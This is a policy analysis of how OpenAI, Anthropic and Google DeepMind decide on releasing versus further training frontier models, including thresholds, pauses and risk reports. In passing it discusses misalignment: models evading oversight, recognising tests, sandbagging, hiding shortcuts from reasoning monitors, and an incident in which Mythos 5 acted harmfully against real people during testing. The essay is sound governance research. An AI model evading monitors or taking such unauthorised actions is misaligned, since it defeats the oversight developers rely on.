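Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the rate would make a year's progress equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

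In July Anthropic also decided how to treat a borderline case, in which other sources of progress decline and AI's own research makes up the loss. Models then improve at the old rate, but without AI they would have improved half as fast. Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because the trend gives no reason to expect further acceleration. That is defensible if the purpose is to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could be responsible for half of all progress without triggering either commitment to delay, unless the models could also replace the whole research staff.

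The table compares the conditions before and after the rewrite.

| Decision | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Both ASL-3 standards, or equally good interim measures, for a model over the weapons threshold | ASL-3 protections or better for a model that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons; delay in the two competitor cases |
| Internal use | Deployment Standard, met through access controls and monitoring | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research |
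| Further training | ASL-3 Security Standard, or an equally good interim measure | Delay in the two competitor cases; otherwise the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic still has a fairly definite condition for releasing some models, but none that applies unconditionally to training. The security controls among its ASL-3 protections remain in force, but the company no longer says that it would stop training if they failed. In version 3.1 it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic was already free to pause, as any company is, and the addition gives outsiders little indication of when it would.

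### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old commitment was badly designed, partly because of the collective action problem and partly because it made honesty harder. If crossing a higher threshold meant a long and costly pause, everyone involved in testing would be under pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure. He thinks a Risk Report makes it easier to be candid because admitting to a danger no longer triggers a penalty.

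Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not meet the higher standards in time. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable states, is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky saw no way to secure the weights against states within a couple of years except by pausing, perhaps for years. He holds that a public goal motivates a company when it is ambitious but achievable. The ASL-3 filters were such a goal, and Anthropic built them.

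Anthropic's experience with biology had also weakened its confidence in thresholds. It had hoped that crossing one would give it clear evidence to show governments that everyone should act. But its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, and those tests are not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such a trial ends.

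One episode shows how hard the thresholds had become to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold for that ability. Crossing the threshold would not have stopped training, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and would have needed to add only the written case on misalignment. It had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The episode therefore supports Karnofsky's complaint about grey areas more than it supports the suspicion that Anthropic removed a threshold it was about to cross.

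The most balanced outside assessment is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI. Their first reaction was rather negative. They expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public commitment to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulators. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, while a Risk Report in which the company calls a danger unacceptable and goes ahead anyway would attract much less attention.

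After a closer look, they became more favourable. In their view, Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use an exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also value the Risk Reports for covering models the company uses only internally.

Their remaining objections are harder to answer. If only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to press for regulation harder than it has. It could also have made further promises without giving up much, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a board vote before deploying a very capable model. Instead, it sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Other developers that copied the old policy may now weaken theirs without publishing anything comparable in return. The collective action argument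 explains why Anthropic would not promise a pause of several years, but not why it didn't promise a short one, which would have done little harm to its position.

### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, and they can quote the company's own statements from 2023. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that the ASL system implicitly required it to pause training temporarily if safety fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which Anthropic wrote for the British government, described the policy as one the company was adopting "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. Under the first version of the policy, equally dangerous models from competitors would not justify relaxing the safety level of Anthropic's own, since doing so could start a race to the bottom.

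Anthropic's defenders reply that the commitment was never absolute. The company always reserved the right to revise the policy, with the board's approval. The 2023 text allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a system that threatened imminent catastrophe. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic widened this exception in the second version. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would also have to press the American government to act.

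This argument defends the later text well, but it doesn't justify how Anthropic talked about it. Readers of the 2023 statements would not have guessed that a rival's ordinary progress could cancel the pause. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. To its credit, Anthropic made the change openly and before it reached the higher levels. Waiting and then relying on a footnote would have damaged trust more. Even so, readers of its newer commitments now have to ask how long they will last.

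### Claude Mythos Preview: withheld without a rule

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations instead. No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this, so the decision was a matter of judgement and was stricter than the written rules. In 2025 Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch and had mentioned phased release as a possible response, but it removed the subject from version 3.0 of the policy.

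Anthropic kept training new models after withholding Mythos Preview from the public. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring test in which each new Anthropic model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, whereas Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast in the month when Anthropic withheld it. The withheld model was therefore unusually good at one part of building its successors, and Mythos 5 followed within months.

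### Model 2 and the August Risk Report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a stronger, unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, in its latest Risk Report (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Employees nevertheless used it heavily, alongside Mythos 5, for coding and other work.

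吕 reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and development. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 had scored 50.3. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85. On a broader index of capabilities, Model 2 was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error.

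The company's reasons for carrying on come in two parts. The first is that AI had clearly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace, so it had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Neither of the commitments to delay could therefore apply. The second is an argument about misalignment, which the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lays out as a series of claims:

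- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from their known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely, given experience with earlier models, the way Anthropic trained these ones, and the results of its alignment tests.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, the company's monitoring and other controls would probably limit the harm in most of the cases it considers.

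Anthropic says this could be wrong if the models are better at covert action than it believes, if they recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities change suddenly as the models get larger.

In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models as very low but not negligible. It argued that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, because staying at the frontier let it do safety research and inform the world about AI. In August it raised the rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In one incident, disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations during a test with its safeguards off. The higher rating did not affect training, because the policy attaches no consequence to it.

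There are reasons to doubt the argument. Anthropic concedes that its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements, so it is harder to tell how close a model is to any threshold. It had also revised the definition of the research threshold only five weeks earlier. In his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company several times concedes versions of his criticisms without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats it assesses.

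Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking Anthropic's claims. METR reviewed the February edition in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report, and by then employees had long been using the model.

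Anthropic also withheld Model 2 while training continued, but it did so because it had never meant to sell the model, whereas it had good reason to think Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The decision that mattered for safety was whether to let Model 2 do so much of the company's work, and on that point the policy requires only that Anthropic publish an analysis.

### The measures of November 2026

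In June, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. By September it had at least prepared for small, automatic pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's, which alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and triggers a pause if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

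On 30 November Anthropic went further without waiting for its rivals. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay in which he also proposed legislation:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued.
- It paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
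- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Version 3.4 does not appear to have required it either, since the company had not announced a highly capable model. The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. It is also evidence against the company's position in June, because Anthropic evidently thought a short delay of its own was worthwhile.

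Together, the first two measures come closest to stopping both release and training, but both stops are partial. Existing products stay on sale, selected users may still get new models, and research continues on a smaller scale. The pause on release lasts until the filters are better, a condition like those in the old policy. The training delay, by contrast, has a minimum length, and Amodei named no standard of security or alignment that the company must reach before pretraining begins.

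The 14-day wait applies to internal use, so it falls outside the four responses. It resembles annawang's proposal for mandatory waiting periods, but covers only capabilities research. The wait gives Anthropic two weeks to find problems before a new model helps build the next one. It would have applied to a model like Model 2, which restrictions on release could not affect.

The training delay will probably have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay in training can postpone capabilities by only days if research continues and other developers do not stop. The delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next training run safer, but outsiders will have only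 the company's own account of what it achieved.

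## Google DeepMind: release approval and protection of model weights

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, separates release from further training more plainly than OpenAI or Anthropic does. When one of its models reaches a dangerous capability, the company must approve safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. To continue training it, the company needs only adequate security for the weights. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024. A provision for pausing development became weaker in the second version and disappeared from the third.

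### Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind (2024) built the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), its name for capability thresholds. Each CCL is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in one of the ways the company has identified. The latest version, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), has five CCLs and recommends a security level for each, based on RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

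| Area | The model reaches the CCL if it... | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cybersecurity | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
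| Acceleration of AI research | has been used to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | 4, if the whole industry adopts it |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the scale. It covers insiders and well-funded attackers who do not work for a state, with measures such as background checks and a response team on duty around the clock. Google accepts that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but still recommends only 2+ because defenders can use AI too and stricter security would slow innovation.

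Some of these thresholds used to be easier to check. Under the February 2025 framework, a model reached one of the cybersecurity CCLs if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. For accelerating AI research, the first version of the framework set the threshold at a threefold speed-up of algorithmic progress, and the second gave a doubling of overall progress as an example. Neither threshold has had a number since September 2025. "Expected harm" is closer to what people fear but much harder to measure. In its framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google DeepMind based its estimates of harm from weapons on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, and called the estimates highly uncertain.

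Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels for dangers that are significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the latter level if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

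### Early-warning tests

Google starts testing for a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before it expects a model to reach it. It sets the alert threshold for these early-warning evaluations low enough to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. As at OpenAI, testers give the model supporting software and extra computing power. If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and draws up a response plan.

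The response has two parts. Deployment mitigations, such as safety training, monitoring and identity checks, guard against misuse and misalignment while a model is in use. Security mitigations protect the weights from theft and unauthorised changes.

Early-warning tests work only if they are run often enough. In 2024 Google aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The second version promised only regular testing of the most powerful models. Under version 3.1, Google carries out a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and runs lighter checks on various checkpoints as each round of later training ends. It also commits to managing risk "as appropriate" throughout development, but sets no date for fully assessing a model that stays inside the company. The full assessment is therefore tied to release,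 although its results also matter for training and internal use.

### From a hold on development to a test of acceptable risk

The 2024 version of the framework contains Google's firmest language on pausing. If a model set off an alert before suitable mitigations were ready, Google "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols. This was meant to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security, and that none was deployed after reaching one without appropriate deployment mitigations. Poor security could therefore stop training before theft of the weights would be dangerous.

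Google could meet the commitment simply by adopting a more precise set of early-warning tests, which counted as a further protocol. It had also described five levels of security, from ordinary corporate controls to allowing almost no one access to the weights, but had not yet decided which level each CCL needed. It aimed to have the whole framework working by early 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added the missing security levels but weakened the provision for a pause. If the available mitigations might not be enough, the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until they were (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google recommended the security levels to the whole industry and considered them of limited use unless everyone followed them.

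Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) dropped the sentence about a hold and replaced it with criteria for acceptable risk. Version 3.1 keeps most of them. For a model that has reached a misuse threshold, Google considers the risk acceptable if the deployment mitigations and the security are both good enough, but it requires the deployment mitigations only for external deployment. For further development, security is enough. Google can satisfy that condition in one of three ways:

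- The security reaches the recommended level.
- Google judges the security adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.
- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Further development therefore still depends on a judgement that Google makes itself, and the company doesn't commit to halting if the security falls short. A reader can infer that training would then carry an unacceptable risk and ought to stop. METR presumably made that inference when its survey counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development at the end of 2025. Version 3.1 tightened the wording slightly by dropping "for example" from version 3.0's statement that the risk was acceptable "if, for example," Google met the criteria.

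Allowing Google to match other companies' security rests on the same reasoning about marginal risk as OpenAI's clause on rivals, and it has the same limit. Google also expects its security to guard against a model copying itself out of the company, and a rival's weak security does not reduce that risk.

The larger weakness is that Google's condition for training covers little besides the security of the weights. OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is being developed. Google says it also applies mitigations during training, but it does not make further training depend on containing or monitoring the model. Google treats checkpoints as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, so a new run would normally produce a new model. The framework has no rule against starting to train this successor while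 the old model's security is inadequate.

### Who approves a release

When a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google's staff first build safeguards and try to break them. They then estimate the remaining risk, taking into account how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will offer the model, what similar models on the market already allow, and how often people have attempted the relevant misuse. They add a safety case, and Google can release the model only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the result. For a model at a Tracked Capability Level, the risk estimate is enough without a safety case.

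The rule now covers more releases. In February 2025 it applied only to general availability, so a limited release did not need an approved safety case. Since September 2025 it has covered external deployment in general. For a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, Google may skip the full capability assessment if the governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable.

Over the same period, Google has become less specific about who approves. The second version of its framework named three bodies that might review response plans: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. Version 3.1 refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation, but names no council or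 official. At OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders know that the chief executive is responsible for the decision.

### When internal use needs a safety case

Under version 3.0, Google needed an approved safety case for large-scale internal use of a model that had reached a CCL for AI research. Version 3.1 changed "large-scale" to "high-risk", meaning use by employees that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security systems or automating AI research. The new criterion is better targeted, because one agent rewriting access controls may be more dangerous than thousands of copies summarising documents. It also gives Google more discretion, because deciding which uses are high-risk requires judgment.

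A model that reaches the stealth threshold needs periodic misalignment risk assessments that cover high-risk internal use, but it does not need a safety case. A model that reaches only a misuse threshold needs neither for internal use. Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against employees who might misuse it.

The safety case requirement may take effect too late for models that accelerate AI research. In 2024 a model reached this CCL if it "could" significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory. The wording changed to "can or has been used" in February 2025 and to only "has been used" in September 2025. Google now has to observe faster progress before it can conclude that a model has reached the CCL, and by then the model has already been doing the work for which it needed a safety case. The alert threshold should give earlier notice, and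 measuring real progress is probably more reliable than guessing from a benchmark, but the rule no longer covers a model that could speed up research and has not yet done so.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's handling of Gemini 4 Argon shows how the rules work when a company releases models quickly. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Cybersecurity defenders got access first, according to Riley's *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). Thirteen days later, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

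Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the CCLs and covers independent outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. It also examines whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but humans remained involved.

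On this finding, Argon had not reached the CCL for acceleration, so its internal use did not require a safety case under that CCL, and its training did not require a higher level of security. The conclusion depends on what counts as substantial acceleration. Google no longer gives a figure for this, so outsiders cannot tell how far Google is from its threshold.

The safety report also covers the risk of losing control of Argon, and assesses whether the model games its tasks, cheats or oversteps its instructions. These questions matter during training as well as after release. Version 3.1 cites monitoring a model's written reasoning as an example of a safeguard for risky internal use, but a training mistake could weaken it. For instance, a model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning might learn to take them without mentioning them. Strong security for the weights would not prevent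 this, and Google's conditions for further development do not require the company to check for it.

Argon's restricted release did not stop Google from building stronger models. On 28 October, fifteen days after Argon's general release, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Carbon in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, describing it as the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Google had almost certainly been training Carbon while it was still withholding Argon from the public. Carbon was also open only to selected users at first. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, its index of published model summaries, listed Argon but not Carbon.

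### The three developers' rules

The frameworks differ mainly in what could stop training. OpenAI commits to halting training when a model reaches Critical capability, but it can wait until after the halt begins to write the standard for resuming. Anthropic commits to a delay only when its competitors are well behind or demonstrably careful, and otherwise decides case by case. Google DeepMind requires adequate security for the model weights but does not commit to halting training if that security is lacking.

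| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for restricting release | High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity | Ability to help novices make known chemical or biological weapons; for a highly capable model, also the two competitor cases | Any CCL or Tracked Capability Level |
| Trigger for restricting further training | Critical capability in any tracked category | A highly capable model in one of the two competitor cases | Inadequate security for a model that has reached a threshold; no explicit halt |
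| Internal use | Safety review before internal use begins; misalignment safeguards before large-scale use of a High cyber model | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk; experimental 14-day wait before use in capabilities research | Approval before high-risk use of a model at an AI research CCL or the stealth threshold; a safety case only at the CCL |
| Condition for resuming | Safeguards and security controls specified to a Critical standard; separately, they must sufficiently minimise the risk during development | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or loss of a significant lead; in the other case, risk reduced at least as much as competitors have reduced theirs | None stated; by implication, security that Google judges adequate |
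| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve a case that relies heavily on marginal risk | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Can a rival's conduct loosen the rule? | Yes, if a rival lacks comparable safeguards; OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective | Yes; the commitment to delay lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Yes; weaker safeguards on similar public models count in favour of release, and matching others' security can be enough for training |

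## The argument that release and training carry different risks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can each withhold a model from the public and go on training it. The best defence of this practice is that release and training create different dangers. A stranger who wants a model's help with a weapon must be able to use the model, so that danger comes with release. Theft is a danger even before release, because a thief can steal a model that nobody outside the company has used.

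### Access and existence

In the talk *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter distinguishes the front door, through which users reach a dangerous model, from the back door, through which thieves steal its weights. The developer can train the model to refuse users, but thieves who have the weights can train those refusals away. Anthropic built its 2023 policy on much the same distinction, between the risks of using a model and the risks of merely possessing one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still treats harm through the company's products separately from harm through stolen weights.

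Theft is only one of the dangers that can arise without a release. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating in September 2026, it said that serious harm from cyberattacks could come from malicious users or from unauthorised actions by the model itself. It noted that the model could take such actions during internal development as well as after release. Another danger is runaway self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. OpenAI fears that new capabilities could then appear too fast for its staff to identify the risks, and that people could lose control of the system.

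| Danger | What it requires | Main protection | When the protection must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | Access to the running model | Release safeguards | Before release |
| Theft of the weights | Weights worth stealing | Security controls | Before training produces such weights |
| Misaligned action inside the company | A model that can act, in training or internal use | Development safeguards | Before the model gets tools and permissions it could abuse |
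| Runaway self-improvement | Use of the model in AI research | Limits on that use, and oversight that keeps pace | Before the model does much of the research |

OpenAI's rules reflect these differences. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards before release, because any of its many customers might ask it for help with a weapon. A model with High capability in self-improvement needs security controls but no additional safeguards before release. This makes sense if the danger is that the model speeds up OpenAI's own research, since refusing customers' requests would not slow that research.

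The two decisions also call for different evidence. In 2023 Anthropic planned to check first whether a model had dangerous knowledge at any stage of its training, including before it had learned to refuse, which matters if the weights are stolen. Before deployment, Anthropic would check whether world-class experts could extract that knowledge with all safeguards running, and it expected them to spend at least dozens of hours on each subject. A model could easily have the knowledge even if the experts couldn't extract it. Anthropic could then deploy the model safely, but would still need to guard the weights.

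The argument that release and training carry different risks is as old as the frameworks themselves. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers state when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying AI systems "and/or" scaling up their capabilities. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the companies, objected that OpenAI had set several thresholds far too high but liked that there was "one threshold for deployment, and another for further training".

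### What a developer can take back

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can still limit or withdraw it after release. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists the options: restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer may well need these options. O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Deployment Corrections* (2023) that testing before release is unlikely to find every catastrophic risk, because the methods are immature and a general-purpose model has too many uses to check. People also make a released model more capable by connecting it to new tools or finding better ways to prompt it.

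Under Anthropic's first policy, if a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency. If a model passed a threshold during training, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. Both plans work only while the company has the only copy, because it cannot recall stolen weights.

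Withdrawing access has limits too. A customer who has already obtained a working attack on a power company's software keeps it after the developer closes the account. OpenAI tracks only capabilities whose harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy, so in the areas its framework covers, withdrawing access may come too late for the first victims. It still prevents further misuse of the model through that account, whereas a thief can go on using stolen weights indefinitely.

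This is a good reason to decide on release and training separately, but it supports strict conditions on training. A company can at least partly correct a hasty release, but it cannot undo a theft that happened because it trained a model before its security was strong enough to protect it.

The argument for separating the two decisions applies best to models that a developer keeps on its own servers, and no longer holds if the developer publishes the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that checking users' identities, filtering their requests and overseeing how they use a model depend on controlling the interface between user and model. Publishing the weights gives up that control, so more protection has to come from earlier stages, beginning with pretraining. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that a model needing ASL-3 safeguards might be unable to pass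 its deployment tests if the company released the weights.

### Defenders and safety research

Separating the two decisions also lets a developer release a model to a few people who can do good with it. In 2023 Anthropic gave the example of biological abilities that are useful in cancer research but also dangerous. It would offer a model with these abilities to a small group of vetted researchers whose organisations accepted strict security. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company argue that a release is safe because the people who get access will not misuse the model.

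The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use the same ability to find flaws. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) argues that models like Astra should help defenders fix weaknesses before attackers find them. In an April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI had predicted that such capabilities would soon spread beyond a few American laboratories. If that is right, withholding a model from everyone wastes the short period in which defenders could have had an advantage. That advantage helps only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get a comparable model, and some systems take years to update.

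Another argument for letting training continue is that safety research may depend on it. Besides the training that teaches a model to refuse, researchers may need to train models to find out whether their methods work. While its largest run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI did smaller training runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence about alignment. It prioritized safety and alignment research as it moved its work into more secure computing environments.

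Capable models can also help test the protections. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the barriers around its own training systems. Weaker models would probably have found fewer of the weaknesses. But OpenAI needs such strong barriers mainly because it trains such strong models, so the argument is partly circular. It justifies small, contained, safety-focused training runs. It is a much weaker justification for the next large run, which will produce a model that the researchers do not yet know how to control.

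Finally, a developer that separates the decisions can learn from one stage before it starts the next. According to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026), OpenAI examines the alerts from its employees' use of a model before releasing it to the public. If a single approval covered everything, customers would get the model at the same time as employees, and OpenAI could not learn from internal use before the release. This benefit depends on the protections around internal use, because the employees' work then serves as a test of the model.

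### One trigger for both decisions

If a company used a single threshold to decide when to stop both release and training, no setting would suit both decisions. A threshold low enough to prevent the release of dangerous models would also stop the company from training models that are dangerous mainly when outsiders can use them. If the company raised the threshold enough to let that training continue, it could sell a model that teaches novices to make a known pathogen.

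The opposite mistake is also possible. A model might be excellent at AI research but know almost no biology and be poor at breaking into computers. The company could sell it to the public with little risk of misuse. Using it to train its successors could be far more dangerous, because progress might become too fast for the company to test and monitor what it was making. The rule on training this model's successors should therefore be stricter than the rule on releasing it.

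This is a strong objection to imposing one condition on both decisions, but a weaker one to using one threshold for both, because a company can attach different conditions to the same threshold. In 2023, Anthropic set one condition for training and another for use at its ASL-3 level, which separated the two decisions without a higher threshold for training.

### A worked example

Releasing a model and training the next one can each make the other more dangerous, so their combined risk may not be the simple sum that the argument has assumed so far. A small example with invented numbers shows when this matters.

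Suppose a developer could measure risk in points that combine the likelihood and severity of harm, and could measure benefits in the same points. Let *a* be the risk from serving the model to outsiders, *b* the risk from continuing training, and *c* the extra risk that arises only from doing both. The total risk of doing both is then *a* + *b* + *c*.

Suppose *a* is 4 and *b* is 3, release brings benefits worth 7 points, and further training brings benefits worth 5. Considered alone, release has a net benefit of 3 points (7 − 4) and training has a net benefit of 2 (5 − 3). If separate committees decided on release and training, each ignoring the other decision, both would approve. The table compares the results for a small *c* and a large one.

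| Choice | Benefit | Risk if *c* = 1 | Net result | Risk if *c* = 6 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release only | 7 | 4 | +3 | 4 | +3 |
| Training only | 5 | 3 | +2 | 3 | +2 |
| Both | 12 | 8 | +4 | 13 | −1 |

When *c* is 1, doing both is the best choice, so the committees were right to decide separately. When *c* is 6, each committee's decision is sound for its own question, but together the decisions produce the worst result in the table, and the company would have done better to stop everything.

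Doing both is worth 5 − *c*, while release alone, the better single choice, is worth 3. Separate decisions therefore lead to the wrong choice when *c* is greater than 2, the smaller of the two net benefits. When *c* is greater than 5, doing both is worse than doing neither. The extra risk matters only if release and training each pass their own test, because otherwise the company would not do both. Approving both is the ordinary situation of a developer with one model on sale and the next in training.

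Even when *c* is large, the company can keep two tests instead of adopting a single rule, as long as it considers the other decision when applying each one. If *c* is 6 and training is already under way, release adds a risk of 4 + 6 = 10, which is more than its benefit of 7, so the company should withhold the model. If the model is already on sale, training adds a risk of 3 + 6 = 9, which is more than its benefit of 5, so the company should stop training.

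But then the order of the decisions affects the answer. The whole extra risk counts against whichever decision comes second, so a company that wanted to keep training could decide on training first. In the example, it would then train without releasing, for a gain of 2, when releasing without training would have gained 3. To find the better choice, it would have to consider the two decisions together.

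The extra risk might also be negative. If customers discover a fault that the company's testers missed, the next training run may be safer than it would have been without the release. Requiring two separate tests could then be too strict. OpenAI made a version of this argument in 2023, when it wrote that safety work had to keep drawing on lessons from real-world deployment.

### What could make the extra risk large

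Three links between release and training could make *c* large. Defenders of separate decisions have an answer to each, though some answers are better than others.

The most obvious link between release and training is money, because income from a released model helps the developer pay for a larger training run than it could otherwise afford. If the next model is dangerous, selling the current one has helped to create it. A defender of separating the two decisions can reply that the income from one model makes little difference to a company that has other products and can borrow or raise money from investors. The same income also pays for security and safety research. Anthropic's 2023 plan for a pause relied on customers keeping the models they already had.

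This reply works if a company delays one model by a few months. It would fail if the company kept every new model off the market, because investors eventually expect sales and the older products would lose customers to rivals. The financial link between release and training is therefore weak for a single decision but grows stronger when a company follows the same policy for years.

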